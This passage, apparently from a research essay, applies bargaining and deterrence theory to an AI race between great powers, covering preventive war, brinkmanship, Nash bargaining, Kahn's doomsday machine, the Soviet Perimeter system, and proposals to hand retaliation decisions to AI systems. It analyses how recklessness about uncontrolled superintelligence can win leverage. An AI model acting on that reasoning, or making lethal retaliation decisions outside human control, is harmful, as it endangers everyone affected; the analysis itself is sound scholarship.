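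If conflict costs too little for both sides to prefer settling, a third party could make up the difference by paying them to settle. If the costs in Jackson and Morelli's example were 0.1 of the stake, the payment would have to be at least 0.15. In other cases it could approach the value of the whole stake, and it is hard to see who could pay that if the stake were the long-term future.

Threatening to take away part of the stake cannot replace such payments. Fey and Ramsay (2009), in *Mechanism design goes to war*, show that the same cost threshold applies if a mediator can impose penalties. They also study a case in which each side privately knows what war is worth to it, and all pairs of values that add up to less than the whole stake are equally likely. For every pair, there is a deal that both sides prefer to war, but no procedure can guarantee that they reach one. A guarantee becomes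 possible if an outside power can stop them from going to war once they have seen the terms, so private information is harder to overcome when states cannot bind themselves to accept a result.

### Promises a rising power cannot make

Governments that know everything about each other may still fight if one of them would later have reason to break a peace deal. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) argues that this commitment problem explains some wars better than private information does. After a few years of civil war, the fighters usually know each other's strength and resolve quite well, but many keep fighting. Britain made concessions to Hitler while it was unsure of his aims, and became more willing to fight as it grew more certain of them.

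The most important case for AI is preventive war, which a declining power starts before its rival becomes too strong. Fearon argues that the declining power may fight even if it does not fear an attack, because it fears the terms it would have to accept later, when its rival can demand more. In 1914 Germany and Austria worried about Russia's growing strength. Russia might have wished to promise restraint in the Balkans, but once it was stronger, Austria would have had little choice but to tolerate a more aggressive Russian policy there.

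Powell shows that such fights break out when the shift in power is larger than the bargaining surplus. Suppose war destroys a fraction d of everything at stake, whenever it happens, and both states care about the future almost as much as the present. The declining state then fights if its chance of victory is about to fall by more than d/(1 − d). That chance can fall by about 11 percentage points without causing a fight if war destroys 10 per cent, and by about 43 points if war destroys 30 per cent. If war destroys at least half, no shift is large enough to cause a fight in this way. A lasting shared danger can therefore avert preventive war if it is severe enough.

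A first-strike advantage creates a similar problem. Suppose each side has a 60 per cent chance of winning if it attacks first and a 40 per cent chance if its rival does. If war would cause each side losses worth 0.05 of the stake, each needs at least 0.55 of the stake to refrain from attacking, so no division satisfies both. If the losses would be 0.15, each needs only 0.45, and an even split satisfies both. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages often cause wars by themselves. Even in July 1914, when leaders had extreme views about the value of attacking first, they did not think this advantage ruled out every settlement.

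He also doubts that a pure trust dilemma could cause a war between two states, because they could solve it by talking. Katzke and Futerman, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, think an AI race may have this structure. If it does, agreement should be fairly easy once both governments see the situation the same way. If they still failed to agree, that would suggest that at least one government still hoped to gain by racing alone.

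Some concessions also shift power. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union a few small islands in the Gulf of Finland, partly because it thought Stalin would use them to press for more. A concession on advanced chips could raise the same fear, since the recipient could use them to catch up. Powell reports that in a model of such bargaining, states avoid war if each concession changes the balance of power only slightly, but a single concession that changes it sharply can lead to war.

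Finally, peace is itself a burden if each side must stay armed against the other. In 1953 President Eisenhower worried that deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely could drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship, and he wondered whether the country might have to start a war at the most favorable moment. A state may decide that one dangerous war is better than decades of deterrence. Shared danger makes war less attractive, but it does not reduce the burden of staying armed.

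### When the danger will pass

A second example, also with invented numbers, shows why it matters how long a danger lasts. A and B have one thing worth 1 to divide today and another worth 1 to divide later. A fight today would settle both divisions. A has a 0.8 probability of winning today but only 0.05 if the two wait, perhaps because B is about to complete a powerful AI system. A fight reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. A fight today also has a 20 per cent chance of destroying everything they could divide.

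If A fights today, it can expect 0.8 × 0.8 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.18. To prevent this, B can offer A everything today, which is worth 1, but B can't credibly promise to accept less in the later period than it could then expect from fighting. If a later fight carries no risk of ruin, B could expect 0.95 − 0.1 = 0.85 from it, so it will leave A at most 0.15. A therefore fights, because peace is worth at most 1.15 to it, less than the 1.18 it expects from fighting.

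Both sides would gain from a deal that they could rely on. A fight is worth 1.18 to A and 0.22 to B, so it wastes 0.60 of the 2 units available. But if B waits, the value it gets from fighting rises from 0.22 to 0.85. This increase of 0.63 is slightly larger than the 0.60 that a deal would save, so it meets Powell's condition for a fight.

If the danger persists, a later fight is worth only 0.8 × 0.95 − 0.1 = 0.66 to B, so B can credibly leave A 0.34 in the later period. Peace is then worth up to 1.34 to A.

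| | No danger | 20% danger today only | 20% danger in both periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's payoff from fighting today | 1.50 | 1.18 | 1.18 |
| The most A can get from peace | 1.15 | 1.15 | 1.34 |
| Result | A fights | A fights | A settlement is possible |

Today, the danger discourages A from attacking. Later, it discourages B from using its new strength to take back what it promised, which makes B's promise credible. The danger can therefore support a deal only if it lasts as long as the deal.

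With these numbers, A is close to indifferent. If the danger today is 20 per cent, a later danger of just over 3 per cent would be enough for peace. If only today's fight were dangerous, peace would require a danger of about 22 per cent, compared with about 14 per cent if the danger were the same in both periods.

A fall from 0.8 to 0.05 would be extraordinary in most rivalries, but the sudden military leap that Katzke and Futerman describe could cause one. If the same leap allowed the winner to disarm its rival safely, it would also remove the nuclear danger that had restrained both sides. Because the power shift and the loss of restraint would happen at the same time, today's leader would have its strongest reason to attack just before the leap.

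### Prizes that cannot be split

Fearon's third explanation is that some stakes are indivisible. Before the Franco-Prussian War, for example, France and Prussia disagreed over who would take the Spanish throne, which only one prince could hold. Fearon finds this explanation less convincing than the other two because states can usually compensate each other with money or concessions on other issues, and they can also take turns or draw lots. When they don't, he thinks domestic politics is more likely to be the obstacle than the indivisibility of the stakes.

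Powell goes further and argues that indivisibility is really a commitment problem. War over an indivisible prize is a lottery that also destroys value. Suppose A has a 60 per cent chance of winning and war destroys a fifth of the prize's value. War is then worth 0.48 of the prize to A and 0.32 to B, while drawing lots at the same odds would be worth 0.60 and 0.40. Both prefer the draw beforehand, but whoever loses it may then prefer fighting to accepting the result.

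Control of the first superintelligence can look like an indivisible prize. Two powers could toss a coin for it instead of racing, as Tomasik's risk-loving agents could. But the loser, which would still have its own laboratories and weapons, would have to let its rival acquire the power to rule it. Higher stakes would make the loser more tempted to ignore the result.

### Leaders, coalitions and fear

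Jackson and Morelli add two more reasons bargaining can fail. The first is that leaders may gain from a war that harms their country. In Powell's version, a ruling faction may prefer a large share of a country damaged by war to a smaller share of an intact one, if victory would help it stay in power. Leaders are less likely to gain than in an ordinary war if the catastrophe would kill them too, but those who think they would probably survive and win can still be tempted to fight.

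A deal among several parties may also be unstable. Suppose any two of three AI powers could overpower the third. If they agree to equal thirds, two of them can break away and take half each. The excluded power can then offer one of them more than half to switch sides, and the same thing can happen to any other division. A shared danger gives all three an interest in reaching some agreement, but each can still hope to be in the winning coalition.

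Jackson and Morelli also note an exception to the rule that governments avoid war when it would do them overwhelming harm. A rational government that is certain war is worse than peace may still attack if it fears that its opponent is irrational and will attack anyway. It has this reason to attack only if striking first is better than being struck. A catastrophe that ruined both sides equally, whoever started it, would remove that reason.

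## The case that shared danger rewards whoever will risk more

In Fearon's model, both sides take the losses from conflict as given. But a government can deliberately make a confrontation more dangerous, in the hope that its rival will give in first. If this works, the danger still produces an agreement, but one that favours the side more willing to risk ruin.

### Threats that leave something to chance

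Suppose two countries can each destroy the other even after absorbing a first strike. An all-out nuclear attack would be suicidal for either country, so neither has much reason to believe the other's threat to launch one. Since both have the same power to destroy, one might expect their arsenals to give neither any influence over the other.

The economist Thomas Schelling found a way round this problem. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) calls it "the threat that leaves something to chance". A leader who would never choose a nuclear war might still choose a crisis or a limited war that could get out of hand. Running a 2 per cent risk of disaster can make sense if the prize is valuable enough, so a threat to run that risk can be believable when a threat of certain ruin is not. The crisis then becomes a competition in risk-taking. Each side keeps deciding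 whether to hold on a little longer, until one finds the risk too high and backs down, or until events really do get out of control. (A state could instead try to make certain ruin believable by automating its retaliation, so that no leader could call it off.)

Brinkmanship does not require boldness. Powell (2003), in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, points out that both sides may hate the risk they are running, as long as they hate giving in even more.

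Powell sets two conditions for a dispute to work this way. Both sides must regard some outcome as worse than giving in, and they must be able to make that outcome more likely by pursuing their aims. An AI race could meet the second condition, since a developer that skips safety tests raises the chance that people will lose control of its systems. But a skipped test is harder for a rival to see than troop movements, and the risk puts no pressure on a rival that doesn't notice it.

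The first condition may not always hold. In Katzke and Futerman's example, the United States regards Chinese dominance as no better than an uncontrolled superintelligence. A government that really thought so could threaten certain ruin, not just a risk of it. If its only alternative were complete defeat, ruin would be no worse, so its rival would have to take the threat seriously.

### Who backs down

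Powell defines a state's resolve as the largest risk of disaster it would run if doing so were sure to make its rival back down. Let w be the value of prevailing, s the cost of submitting and c the cost of disaster. Running a risk r is worth (1 − r)w − rc, and submitting is worth −s. The state therefore prefers to hold on as long as r is less than

(w + s)/(w + c).

If a state values prevailing at 10, submitting at −5 and disaster at −140, its resolve is 15/150, meaning it will accept up to a 10 per cent risk of disaster rather than submit. If it values disaster at −290 instead, its resolve falls to 5 per cent. A state that has more to gain by winning, or more to lose by submitting, will run a larger risk.

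Powell compares a crisis to an auction in which the bids are amounts of risk. The higher bidder wins, but both sides run the risk reached when the lower bidder drops out. If everyone knows which state is more resolute, the other state gives way at the start, because bidding would expose it to danger with no chance of winning. There is then no crisis, and the more resolute state gets what it wants without running any risk.

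Crises occur when each side thinks it may be the more resolute one. A state's resolve is the highest risk of disaster it would accept for certain victory. In a crisis it runs less risk than that, because a little more risk only somewhat improves its chance of winning. In one of Powell's illustrations, each state thinks there is an even chance that the other's resolve is 10 per cent or less, and a state whose own resolve is 10 per cent runs a risk of only about 1.5 per cent. If one state starts out confident that its rival is weak and gradually comes to see the rival as tougher, the risk of disaster first rises, as it gets harder to tell who is more resolute, and then falls once the rival is clearly the tougher one.

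How fast a crisis becomes dangerous does not change the total risk, because states drop out sooner when the danger grows faster. Powell takes this result from the economist Barry Nalebuff. On this model, a faster AI race would not necessarily be riskier, provided both sides could see the danger growing and could stop in time.

In Powell's auction, a state does better when its rival thinks it more resolute, which gives every government a reason to seem reckless. Actually being resolute is a less dependable advantage. Schram and Kenkel, in *Mechanism Design Goes to Nuclear War*, analyse the brinkmanship framework more generally and find that more resolute actors broadly take greater risks and do better. Powell (1988), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship with Two-Sided Incomplete Information*, describes what look like exceptions. He models a crisis as a series of moves in which neither state knows the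 other's resolve, and finds that the more resolute state may lose and that greater resolve can reduce a state's chance of prevailing and its expected payoff.

In the auction, states choose only how long to hold on. Powell later added a trade-off between power and risk, where a challenger that uses more military force also makes escalation more likely. The challenger uses less force when the balance of resolve probably favours the defender. This version is closer to an AI race, because a developer that neglects safety may get ahead as well as frighten its rival. It could therefore gain from recklessness even if the rival never backed down.

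### How much risk a demand is worth

Powell's models concern disputes that one side wins and the other loses. But two powers dividing the future could settle anywhere in the bargaining range. In *Problems of Monopoly and Economic Warfare* (1930), the economist Frederik Zeuthen had already proposed a theory of how two sides might reach a settlement. He considered bargaining between a single buyer and a single seller, and compared how much risk of a breakdown each would accept before taking the other's offer.

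Suppose a party demands y, its rival offers x, and its payoff without a deal is d. If it insists on its demand, there is a probability r that the talks break down. Insisting is then worth (1 − r)u(y) + rd, while accepting the offer is worth u(x). The party will hold out only if

r ≤ (u(y) − u(x))/(u(y) − d).

The fraction on the right is the party's risk limit. It has the same form as Powell's resolve, with acceptance of the rival's offer in place of submission.

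For example, suppose two parties each demand 0.6 of the future, offer the other 0.4, and value every unit equally. A party's limit is 0.2/0.6, or one third, if failure would leave it with 0, and 0.2/1.6, or one eighth, if failure would leave it with −1. If both face the worse outcome, both become more cautious and neither gains an advantage. If only one faces it, that party will give way at any risk between one eighth and one third, while its rival will not.

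Zeuthen's principle is that the next concession comes from the party with the lower limit on the risk of breakdown it will accept. *Two-party Bargaining Processes Based on Subjective Expectations* (Dias and Vetschera, 2022) explains that the longer both sides refuse to move, the more likely it is that something will end the talks, and this risk reaches the lower limit first. The process is much like a brinkmanship crisis, except that the party with the lower limit does not have to surrender. It can reduce its demand just enough that its rival then has the lower limit.

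Zeuthen assumed that each party expects to get its full demand if the talks survive, but Dias and Vetschera let the parties expect less. A more confident bargainer expects to end up nearer its own demand, so it holds out longer and gets better terms. A party can therefore gain from confidence alone, even if it fears a breakdown as much as its rival does.

### How risk limits lead to Nash's division

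Harsanyi (1956), in *Approaches to the Bargaining Problem Before and After the Theory of Games*, connected this rule with Nash's solution. Bishop (1964) explains in *A Zeuthen-Hicks Theory of Bargaining* that Harsanyi restated Zeuthen's theory in terms of modern utility and showed that it implies the same settlement as Nash's.

In the proof, each party's gain is its payoff minus its no-deal payoff. A party's risk limit is then 1 minus the ratio of its gain under its rival's proposal to its gain under its own. Comparing the two limits and multiplying out the fractions shows that the party with the lower limit is the one whose proposal gives the smaller product of the two parties' gains. That party must concede, and it can make its rival concede next only by proposing a division with a larger product than the rival's. The offers therefore move towards the division with the largest product,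 which is Nash's.

The earlier example of 100 units, with no-deal payoffs of 30 and 10, shows how this works. The opening demands and the size of each concession are arbitrary.

| First party demands | Second party demands | First party's limit | Second party's limit | Who concedes next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 50 | 56% | 63% | First |
| 65 | 50 | 43% | 38% | Second |
| 65 | 42 | 20% | 22% | First |
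| 61 | 42 | 9.7% | 9.4% | Second |

The demands converge on 60 and 40, the division that follows from Nash's axioms. The axioms don't mention nerve or threats, but the result is the same as if each side had kept testing how much risk the other would bear.

The result depends on assumptions about the parties' attitudes to risk and the rules of the negotiation. If a party likes gambling over part of the range, the product of gains can have more than one peak, and Dias and Vetschera note that parties who consider only small changes may stop at the wrong one. In *Revising Claims and Resisting Ultimatums in Bargaining Problems*, Spinnewijn and Spinnewyn (2014) study a game in which each side states a claim and chooses how likely it is to let the talks collapse if the other issues an ultimatum. The parties arrive at Nash's solution if they cannot revise their claims, and at Kalai and Smorodinsky's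 if they can revise them without limit.

### When one side dreads ruin more

The earlier model of A and B assumed that both considered ruin equally bad. Now suppose that A counts ruin as a loss of 2 compared with losing the race, while B counts it as 0, no worse than losing. Each has an even chance of winning if the race avoids ruin, and the chance of ruin is 30 per cent. Without a deal, they can expect:

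- A: 0.7 × 0.5 − 0.3 × 2 = −0.25
- B: 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35

The surplus is 0.9, so Nash's solution gives each side a gain of 0.45. A gets 0.2 of the future and B gets 0.8. If both had felt as A does, or both as B does, they would have split the future equally.

Risk limits show why A does so badly. If A demands half and B offers it a fifth, A will hold out only up to a 40 per cent risk of breakdown, but B will hold out up to 67 per cent, so B's insistence on four fifths is more believable than A's insistence on half.

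In this model, A's share is its chance of winning a race that avoids ruin, minus half the amount by which its expected loss from ruin exceeds B's. If ruin happened, A would lose 2.5 on average, which is 0.5 for its even chance of winning plus 2 for the extra harm. B would lose only 0.5. At a 30 per cent danger of ruin, the expected losses are 0.75 for A and 0.15 for B. Half the difference is 0.3, so A's share falls from 0.5 to 0.2.

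B therefore gains by making a race more dangerous, as long as it can count on reaching a deal. If the danger rises from zero to 10 per cent, A's share of a deal falls to 0.4, and at 50 per cent it falls to nothing. Raising the danger from zero to 30 per cent lowers B's own prospects in a race from 0.5 to 0.35, but raises its share of a deal from 0.5 to 0.8.

The effect does not depend on using Nash's solution, since Kalai and Smorodinsky's would give A about 0.27, still much less than half. Its size varies with B's attitude to ruin, which is extreme here. If B counted ruin as a loss of 1, A's share under Nash's solution would be 0.35.

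A government that cares more about whether humanity has a future can thus end up with less say over that future. It accepts 0.2 because it could expect only −0.25 from a race. The same numbers could also describe a government with no special concern for humanity. The 2 measures how bad ruin is relative to the gap between winning and losing, so it would also be high for a government that found its rival's victory quite tolerable. A government that hated its rival would have a lower number and so get better terms, as would one that didn't mind extinction.

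### Where the leverage comes from

A party can gain leverage by being less exposed to the disaster. A weaker party has this advantage when it has less to lose, as the underdog did in the earlier model. A country could also try to reduce its exposure by protecting itself. Powell finds that American missile defence would make a small nuclear state somewhat more likely to back down, though the effect would be modest unless the defences were very good. The United States would also press its interests harder, which would probably make a nuclear strike on it more likely unless the defences were extremely effective. Shelters or missile defences might give one side an advantage in a war, but it is hard to see how they would protect anyone from a hostile superintelligence.

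A party can benefit from caring less about the disaster or more about the dispute, even if disaster would do it just as much physical harm. Powell expects nuclear weapons to deter the United States from overthrowing the governments of small nuclear states, because the balance of resolve clearly favours those states. American interests in regional disputes are rarely vital, while a government facing overthrow has its survival at stake. But because a government can easily fake indifference to disaster, it has to run real risks to be believed. Merely announcing its indifference is no more convincing than the announcements in Fearon's model.

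Committing first can work even when both sides are equally exposed and equally afraid. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, treats taking the right of way from a taxi as a kind of bargaining. If a driver visibly cannot stop, the taxi driver has to brake to avoid a crash, however much both fear one. In the A and B example, if B could irrevocably demand 99 per cent of the future, A would do better to accept the remaining 1 per cent than to race. A could also commit first, but would have to leave B a share worth at least 0.35, which is what B expects from a race.

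Both sides may try to commit, though. *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta, 2023) models this case. Each side's ability to commit comes from what it would lose by backing down, and depends on what the two sides demand. In this model, bargainers who know each other well agree at once, so both sides can try to commit and still reach a deal.

### When the rival becomes reckless too

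A reckless party gains only if its rival stays cautious. Suppose both A and B really count ruin as a loss of 2, with the same even odds and 30 per cent danger. If both are honest, they split the future equally. If B alone convinces A that it does not mind ruin, B gets 0.8 and A gets 0.2. But A can pretend the same. Suppose both do, and they agree on an even split unless the talks fail, which happens with probability f and leaves each with −0.25.

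Copying B is worth 0.5 − 0.75f to A, where f is the chance that the talks fail. This is better than conceding as long as f is below 40 per cent. If f is 20 per cent, each side does better to act recklessly whatever the other does. If both do, each can expect 0.35, compared with 0.5 if both had been honest. Neither wins a larger share, and together they create a 20 per cent chance of a race.

B does benefit from acting recklessly if A thinks the talks are more than 40 per cent likely to fail when both sides do so, because A then prefers to concede. But B has to judge correctly how likely A thinks failure is. Powell's auction also suggests that when B is clearly more resolute, A gives way without a crisis, but that if A starts to match B's resolve, it becomes harder to tell who will back down, and the risk of disaster rises.

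Conceding also affects later disputes. In Powell's model, the less resolute a state thinks its rival is, the harder it presses. A government that gave up most of the future to avoid one race could therefore expect further demands. DiGiovanni describes an AI system with a policy that exploits a willingness to concede. It demands everything if it can prove that the other side would eventually give in. Otherwise, it accepts no less than half and fights if they disagree. Against this policy, a party that always concedes gets nothing, while one that insists on half can reach a deal.

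DiGiovanni's conditional commitments also weaken the advantage of moving first, because a party can commit to refusing an excessive demand even if its rival has already locked that demand in. Alternatively, it can refuse to learn about its rival's commitments until it is ready to make its own, since a rival gains nothing from a commitment that cannot influence anyone. But if both sides do this, each may lock in a demand that the other cannot accept.

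A reputation for standing firm matters less if two powers permanently divide the long-term future between them, because there might be no later dispute of comparable size in which it could help either one. It matters more in the years before such a deal, when the same governments would negotiate repeatedly over chips, inspections and pauses in development, and each could learn how much danger it took to make the other give way.

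## Doomsday machines and automatic retaliation

Brinkmanship raises the risk of disaster during a crisis. Long before a crisis, a government can also arrange for any future breakdown to be worse than it has to be. It might build a weapon that goes off by itself, or have a computer control when to retaliate. This can win the government a larger share of whatever the parties are dividing and deter an attack, though the government might have to live with the result if a breakdown occurs.

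### When a worse fallback buys a larger share

Nash's 1950 theory took the disagreement point as fixed. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extended it to cases where the parties can threaten each other. Each party announces what it will do if the talks fail. These threats determine the disagreement point, and the parties then divide the gains from avoiding it.

Kohlberg and Neyman (2021), in *Cooperative strategic games*, set out the case of transferable utility, where payoffs come in units that the parties can freely hand to each other, like money. If the most the parties can get between them is s, and their threats would leave them with dA and dB, then A receives

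dA + ½(s − dA − dB) = **½s + ½(dA − dB)**.

The division depends only on dA minus dB, so A picks the threat that maximizes this difference and B picks the one that minimizes it.

A threat raises A's share only if carrying it out would hurt B more than A. If A would lose 10 units and B would lose 30, A gains 10 units from the threat, which is half the difference. If both would lose 30, A gains nothing.

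In one of Kohlberg and Neyman's examples, the first player can cooperate or wreck everything. If it cooperates, the first and second players get either 1 and 5 or 2 and 4, depending on what the second player does. If it wrecks everything, both get 0. Carrying out the threat would eliminate the second player's advantage, so Nash's solution splits the maximum total of 6 equally. In a variant, the second player can lower the first player's payoff from wrecking everything by one unit, and the division changes to 2.5 and 3.5.

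By this logic, a doomsday machine doesn't increase its builder's share if both sides would lose the same amount. But a machine that leaves both with nothing takes more from the side that had more. In the earlier example, where a race was worth 0.56 to A and 0.14 to B, Nash's solution gave them 0.71 and 0.29. If B builds a machine that would destroy everything when talks fail, both would get 0 without a deal, so they split the future equally and B gains 0.21.

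This assumes that the machine never goes off. Suppose the parties would certainly settle without it, but with it they lose everything with probability f. B can expect 0.5(1 − f) with the machine and 0.29 without it, so B gains by building it if f is below 42 per cent. A is worse off with the machine even if f is zero.

A threat to ruin everyone is more useful when there are more than two parties. Kohlberg and Neyman's working paper (2017) gives one player the power to reduce every player's payoff to zero, including its own. This power brings no advantage with two players, but with three, the player who has it gets 44 per cent of the total and the others get 28 per cent each. As the number of players grows, that player's share approaches a quarter. The power helps because the solution averages over all the ways the players could split into two opposing camps, and the player who has it can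 cancel the advantage of a larger camp. The player's share drops quickly if using the power carries an extra penalty. In a large group, a penalty equal to half of what everyone would lose reduces the share from 25 per cent to about 6.

If every player acquired the same power, they would be in identical positions again and would share equally, but there would be many machines that could go off by mistake.

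### Making the threat believable

Nash's theory assumes that a party will carry out its threat if talks fail. Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, note that enforcing threats is a much greater problem in Nash's one-off setting than in a repeated relationship with contracts. In Kohlberg and Neyman's first example, a player that wrecks everything loses at least 1 unit and gains nothing. If the players act in their own interest without bargaining, the threat is not credible and they end up with 1 and 5 units.

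*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) restates one of Nash's axioms, that taking strategies away from a player cannot make the game more valuable to that player. This is reasonable if players are already bound to carry out their threats. If they are not, giving up an option can help, as it does for Schelling's driver who visibly cannot stop. A doomsday machine takes away a government's choice not to retaliate. Even between equals, where the machine would not gain the government a larger share, it could still deter an attack.

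### Kahn's machine

Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist at the research organisation RAND, described a doomsday machine in his book *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), which Air Force Magazine excerpted as *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014). The machine would be able to destroy all human life. The United States would build it for perhaps $10 billion, bury it thousands of feet underground and connect it to a computer with hundreds of sensors around the country. If, say, five nuclear bombs exploded over the United States, the computer would set off the machine. Kahn wrote that, apart from the possibility of coding errors, this would seem to be the ideal deterrent to a direct attack.

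Kahn then imagined using the machine against lesser offences. The United States would publish a list of everything the Soviet Union must not do, and the computer would end the world if it detected a violation. The Soviets would rush to build their own machine and publish their own list. The two lists would almost certainly conflict, since each side would probably begin by forbidding the other to build a doomsday machine.

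Wohlstetter (2010), in *Herman Kahn*, a compendium of Kahn's writings, lists six qualities that Kahn wanted in a deterrent: frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, not prone to accidents, and controllable. A doomsday machine would do well on the first two, and perhaps on the next two, but it could not be controlled. If deterrence failed once, or the computer made a mistake, nobody could intervene and everyone would die.

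Kahn objected even to a doomsday machine under human control, because it would give a few people the power of life and death over the whole world. He also thought that a rival might find the machine more provoking than anything short of an attack. He estimated that perhaps two thirds of the world's people did not feel involved in the American quarrel with the Soviet Union, and he thought it wrong to threaten them with near annihilation because of it. He expected most decision-makers to accept a large risk of surprise attack, or concessions close to surrender, rather than build the machine.

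Kahn asked people to choose between a force that no attack could disable but that carried a 1 per cent risk of accidental war, and one that was safe from accidents but vulnerable to a clever attack. Most chose the second. He was more worried by the Homicide Pact Machine than by the Doomsday Machine. It would automatically destroy both countries but not the rest of the world. It had many of the same faults as the Doomsday Machine, but some people no longer found the idea strange.

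Kahn believed that the United States and the Soviet Union would not build a doomsday machine, mainly because both had so much to lose. He was less sure about future powers that might be "desperate or ambitious enough to gamble all".

### The Soviet Perimeter system

The Soviet Union built something that people often compare to Kahn's machine. Perimeter, or "Dead Hand" in the Western press, entered service in the mid-1980s. It would not destroy the world by itself, but it could order a nuclear strike after the country's leaders were dead. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, describes roughly this sequence:

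1. The early-warning system raises an alarm, and the General Staff connects the political and military leaders by a secure conference call.
2. The leaders can issue a preliminary command. In peacetime the forces are physically unable to carry out a launch order, and this command makes it possible. It also gives a reserve command post permission to act if certain conditions are met.
3. The General Staff waits for confirmation, normally nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. Leaders who are still alive then decide whether to launch, and can choose not to.
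4. If the reserve post confirms the explosions and finds that both the leadership and the General Staff's central command post are gone, it can issue the launch order itself.
5. Special command missiles take off and transmit the order directly to missile silos, bypassing the rest of the chain of command.

People therefore had to activate the system before it could do anything. Podvig says that outsiders do not know how much freedom the officers at the reserve post would have after that. Soviet documents from the 1980s discuss a fully automatic mode, which the leaders would have switched on during a period of threat after warning the adversary. According to Podvig, the documents also show that the idea lacked support among the leadership and that the system never operated this way. Someone would still have had to assess the situation before launching.

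Other accounts conflict with this one. In 1992 Varfolomey Korobushin, a former senior officer of the Soviet missile forces, described a system that would launch every missile automatically once activated. That same year Andrian Danilevich, who had advised the General Staff on doctrine, said that the Soviets had considered automatic triggers but rejected them as too dangerous. A RAND report on inadvertent nuclear war describes Dead Hand as an automated system that allows a launch without oversight by national leaders. It lists Dead Hand falsely indicating an attack as one of three main routes to such a war. The documents Podvig cites are better evidence than interviews given from memory, but *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems* (Ryabikhin, 2019) notes that the system's characteristics are still officially unknown.

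Russia kept Perimeter top secret for many years. The commander of its missile forces confirmed in a 2011 newspaper interview that the system existed and was on duty. Before that, an American planner who knew nothing of Perimeter could still have believed that killing the Soviet leaders would prevent retaliation. A secret machine cannot deter an attack, because it does not change what the attacker expects. The plan to warn the adversary would have solved this problem if the adversary had believed the warning. That was far from certain, since the Soviet Union's 1982 promise not to use nuclear weapons first met with considerable scepticism.

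Perimeter could also be useful even if nobody abroad knew about it. Valery Yarynich, one of its developers, said that it guarded against hasty decisions. A leader who received an uncertain warning could activate the system and wait, knowing that retaliation would still be possible if he died. If Yarynich was right, Perimeter made a false alarm less likely to start a war, despite its reputation as a doomsday machine.

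### American proposals and recent events

The United States also developed rockets that could broadcast launch orders in flight, but people would have had to decide to use them. In *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (2019), Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin proposed an AI-based system with responses decided in advance, because they worried that faster and stealthier missiles would leave a president too little time to respond.

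American policy has since moved in the other direction. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and a November 2026 agreement between Presidents Trump and Xi covers all major military AI decisions. Neither agreement prevents a country from automating the warning and analysis its leaders would rely on.

In the summer of 2025 the former Russian president Dmitry Medvedev referred to Dead Hand in a public dispute with Trump, who announced on 1 August that he had ordered two nuclear submarines to new positions. Russia can now use the system's reputation as a threat, though this threat did not make Trump back down.

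Russia also changed its official nuclear doctrine in 2020, reserving the right to use nuclear weapons once it receives reliable data that ballistic missiles are on their way, without waiting for explosions. A 2024 amendment extended this to mass launches of other air and space weapons. Podvig thinks the purpose may be to keep attackers uncertain, and that actual procedures have probably stayed much the same.

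### Deterrence against accidents

A calculation with invented numbers shows how reliable an automatic device has to be. Suppose the yearly chance that a rival attacks is 1 per cent without the device and 0.1 per cent with it. The device then lowers the yearly chance of an attack by 0.9 percentage points. If an attack without the device would be as bad as the device going off, a government would be better off with the device as long as the yearly chance of a false trigger was below 0.9 per cent.

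A doomsday machine would do more harm than the attack it is meant to deter. If the attack would do a fraction h of the machine's harm, the yearly chance of a false trigger must be below h × 1% − 0.1% for the machine to reduce expected harm.

| Harm from an attack without the machine, compared with the machine going off | Yearly chance of a false trigger must be below |
|---|---|
| Equally bad | 0.9% |
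| Half as bad | 0.4% |
| One fifth as bad | 0.1% |
| One tenth as bad | No chance is low enough |

These figures probably overstate the machine's benefit, because they assume that a rival is otherwise quite likely to attack. If ordinary nuclear forces already keep the yearly chance of an attack at 0.1 per cent, the machine can reduce it by no more than that, and its yearly chance of a false trigger must be even lower for the machine to be worth building. If the rival builds a machine in response, the chance of a false trigger roughly doubles.

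Small yearly risks also add up. A 0.1 per cent yearly risk of a false trigger becomes about 5 per cent over fifty years and 63 per cent over a thousand, which matters if the machine is supposed to protect a permanent division of the future. Activating the device only in a crisis would reduce the risk. A device with a 1 per cent yearly rate of false triggers that was active for only two weeks a year would have a risk of about 0.04 per cent a year. But false alarms may be more common, or harder to recognise, during a crisis.

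Soviet designers aimed to make an unauthorised launch about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. No test could have confirmed that they had succeeded. On the night of 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites indicated several missile launches from the United States. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, looked for visual confirmation, concluded that the alarm was false and told his superiors. Even if he had mistaken it for a real attack, the leadership would normally have waited for explosions before launching, so his judgement was not the only safeguard.

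*Nuclear weapons, AI and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) describes a different safeguard in the American warning system. Duty officers at some command centres had one set of displays with data straight from certain sensors and another with an analysis based on all of them, so they could notice when the two differed.

The designers of the Soviet satellite system trusted automation more. Ryabikhin reports that they removed a channel that let operators judge the situation from images. They argued that leading experts had written and repeatedly checked the software, while operators were less well trained and subject to their emotions. Software written by experts may well make fewer routine mistakes than a tired officer, but it is harder to know how it will behave in situations the experts did not foresee.

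### AI systems that retaliate in proportion

Forethought suggests that AI could make automatic retaliation much less crude. Each power would give decision-making authority to AI systems that were programmed to retaliate against any breach of an agreement, even if retaliation no longer served a purpose by then. Unlike Kahn's machine, these systems could answer a small breach with a small response. (Forethought also considers AI systems that would hold a government to its own promises.)

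Graduated responses would reduce the harm from a false alarm. They would also make threats against minor violations more credible, since no rival expects a government to destroy the world over a hidden chip factory. But the punishment has to be large enough to deter. If a breach is worth 10 units to a rival and the system detects only half of all breaches, the punishment must be at least 20 units.

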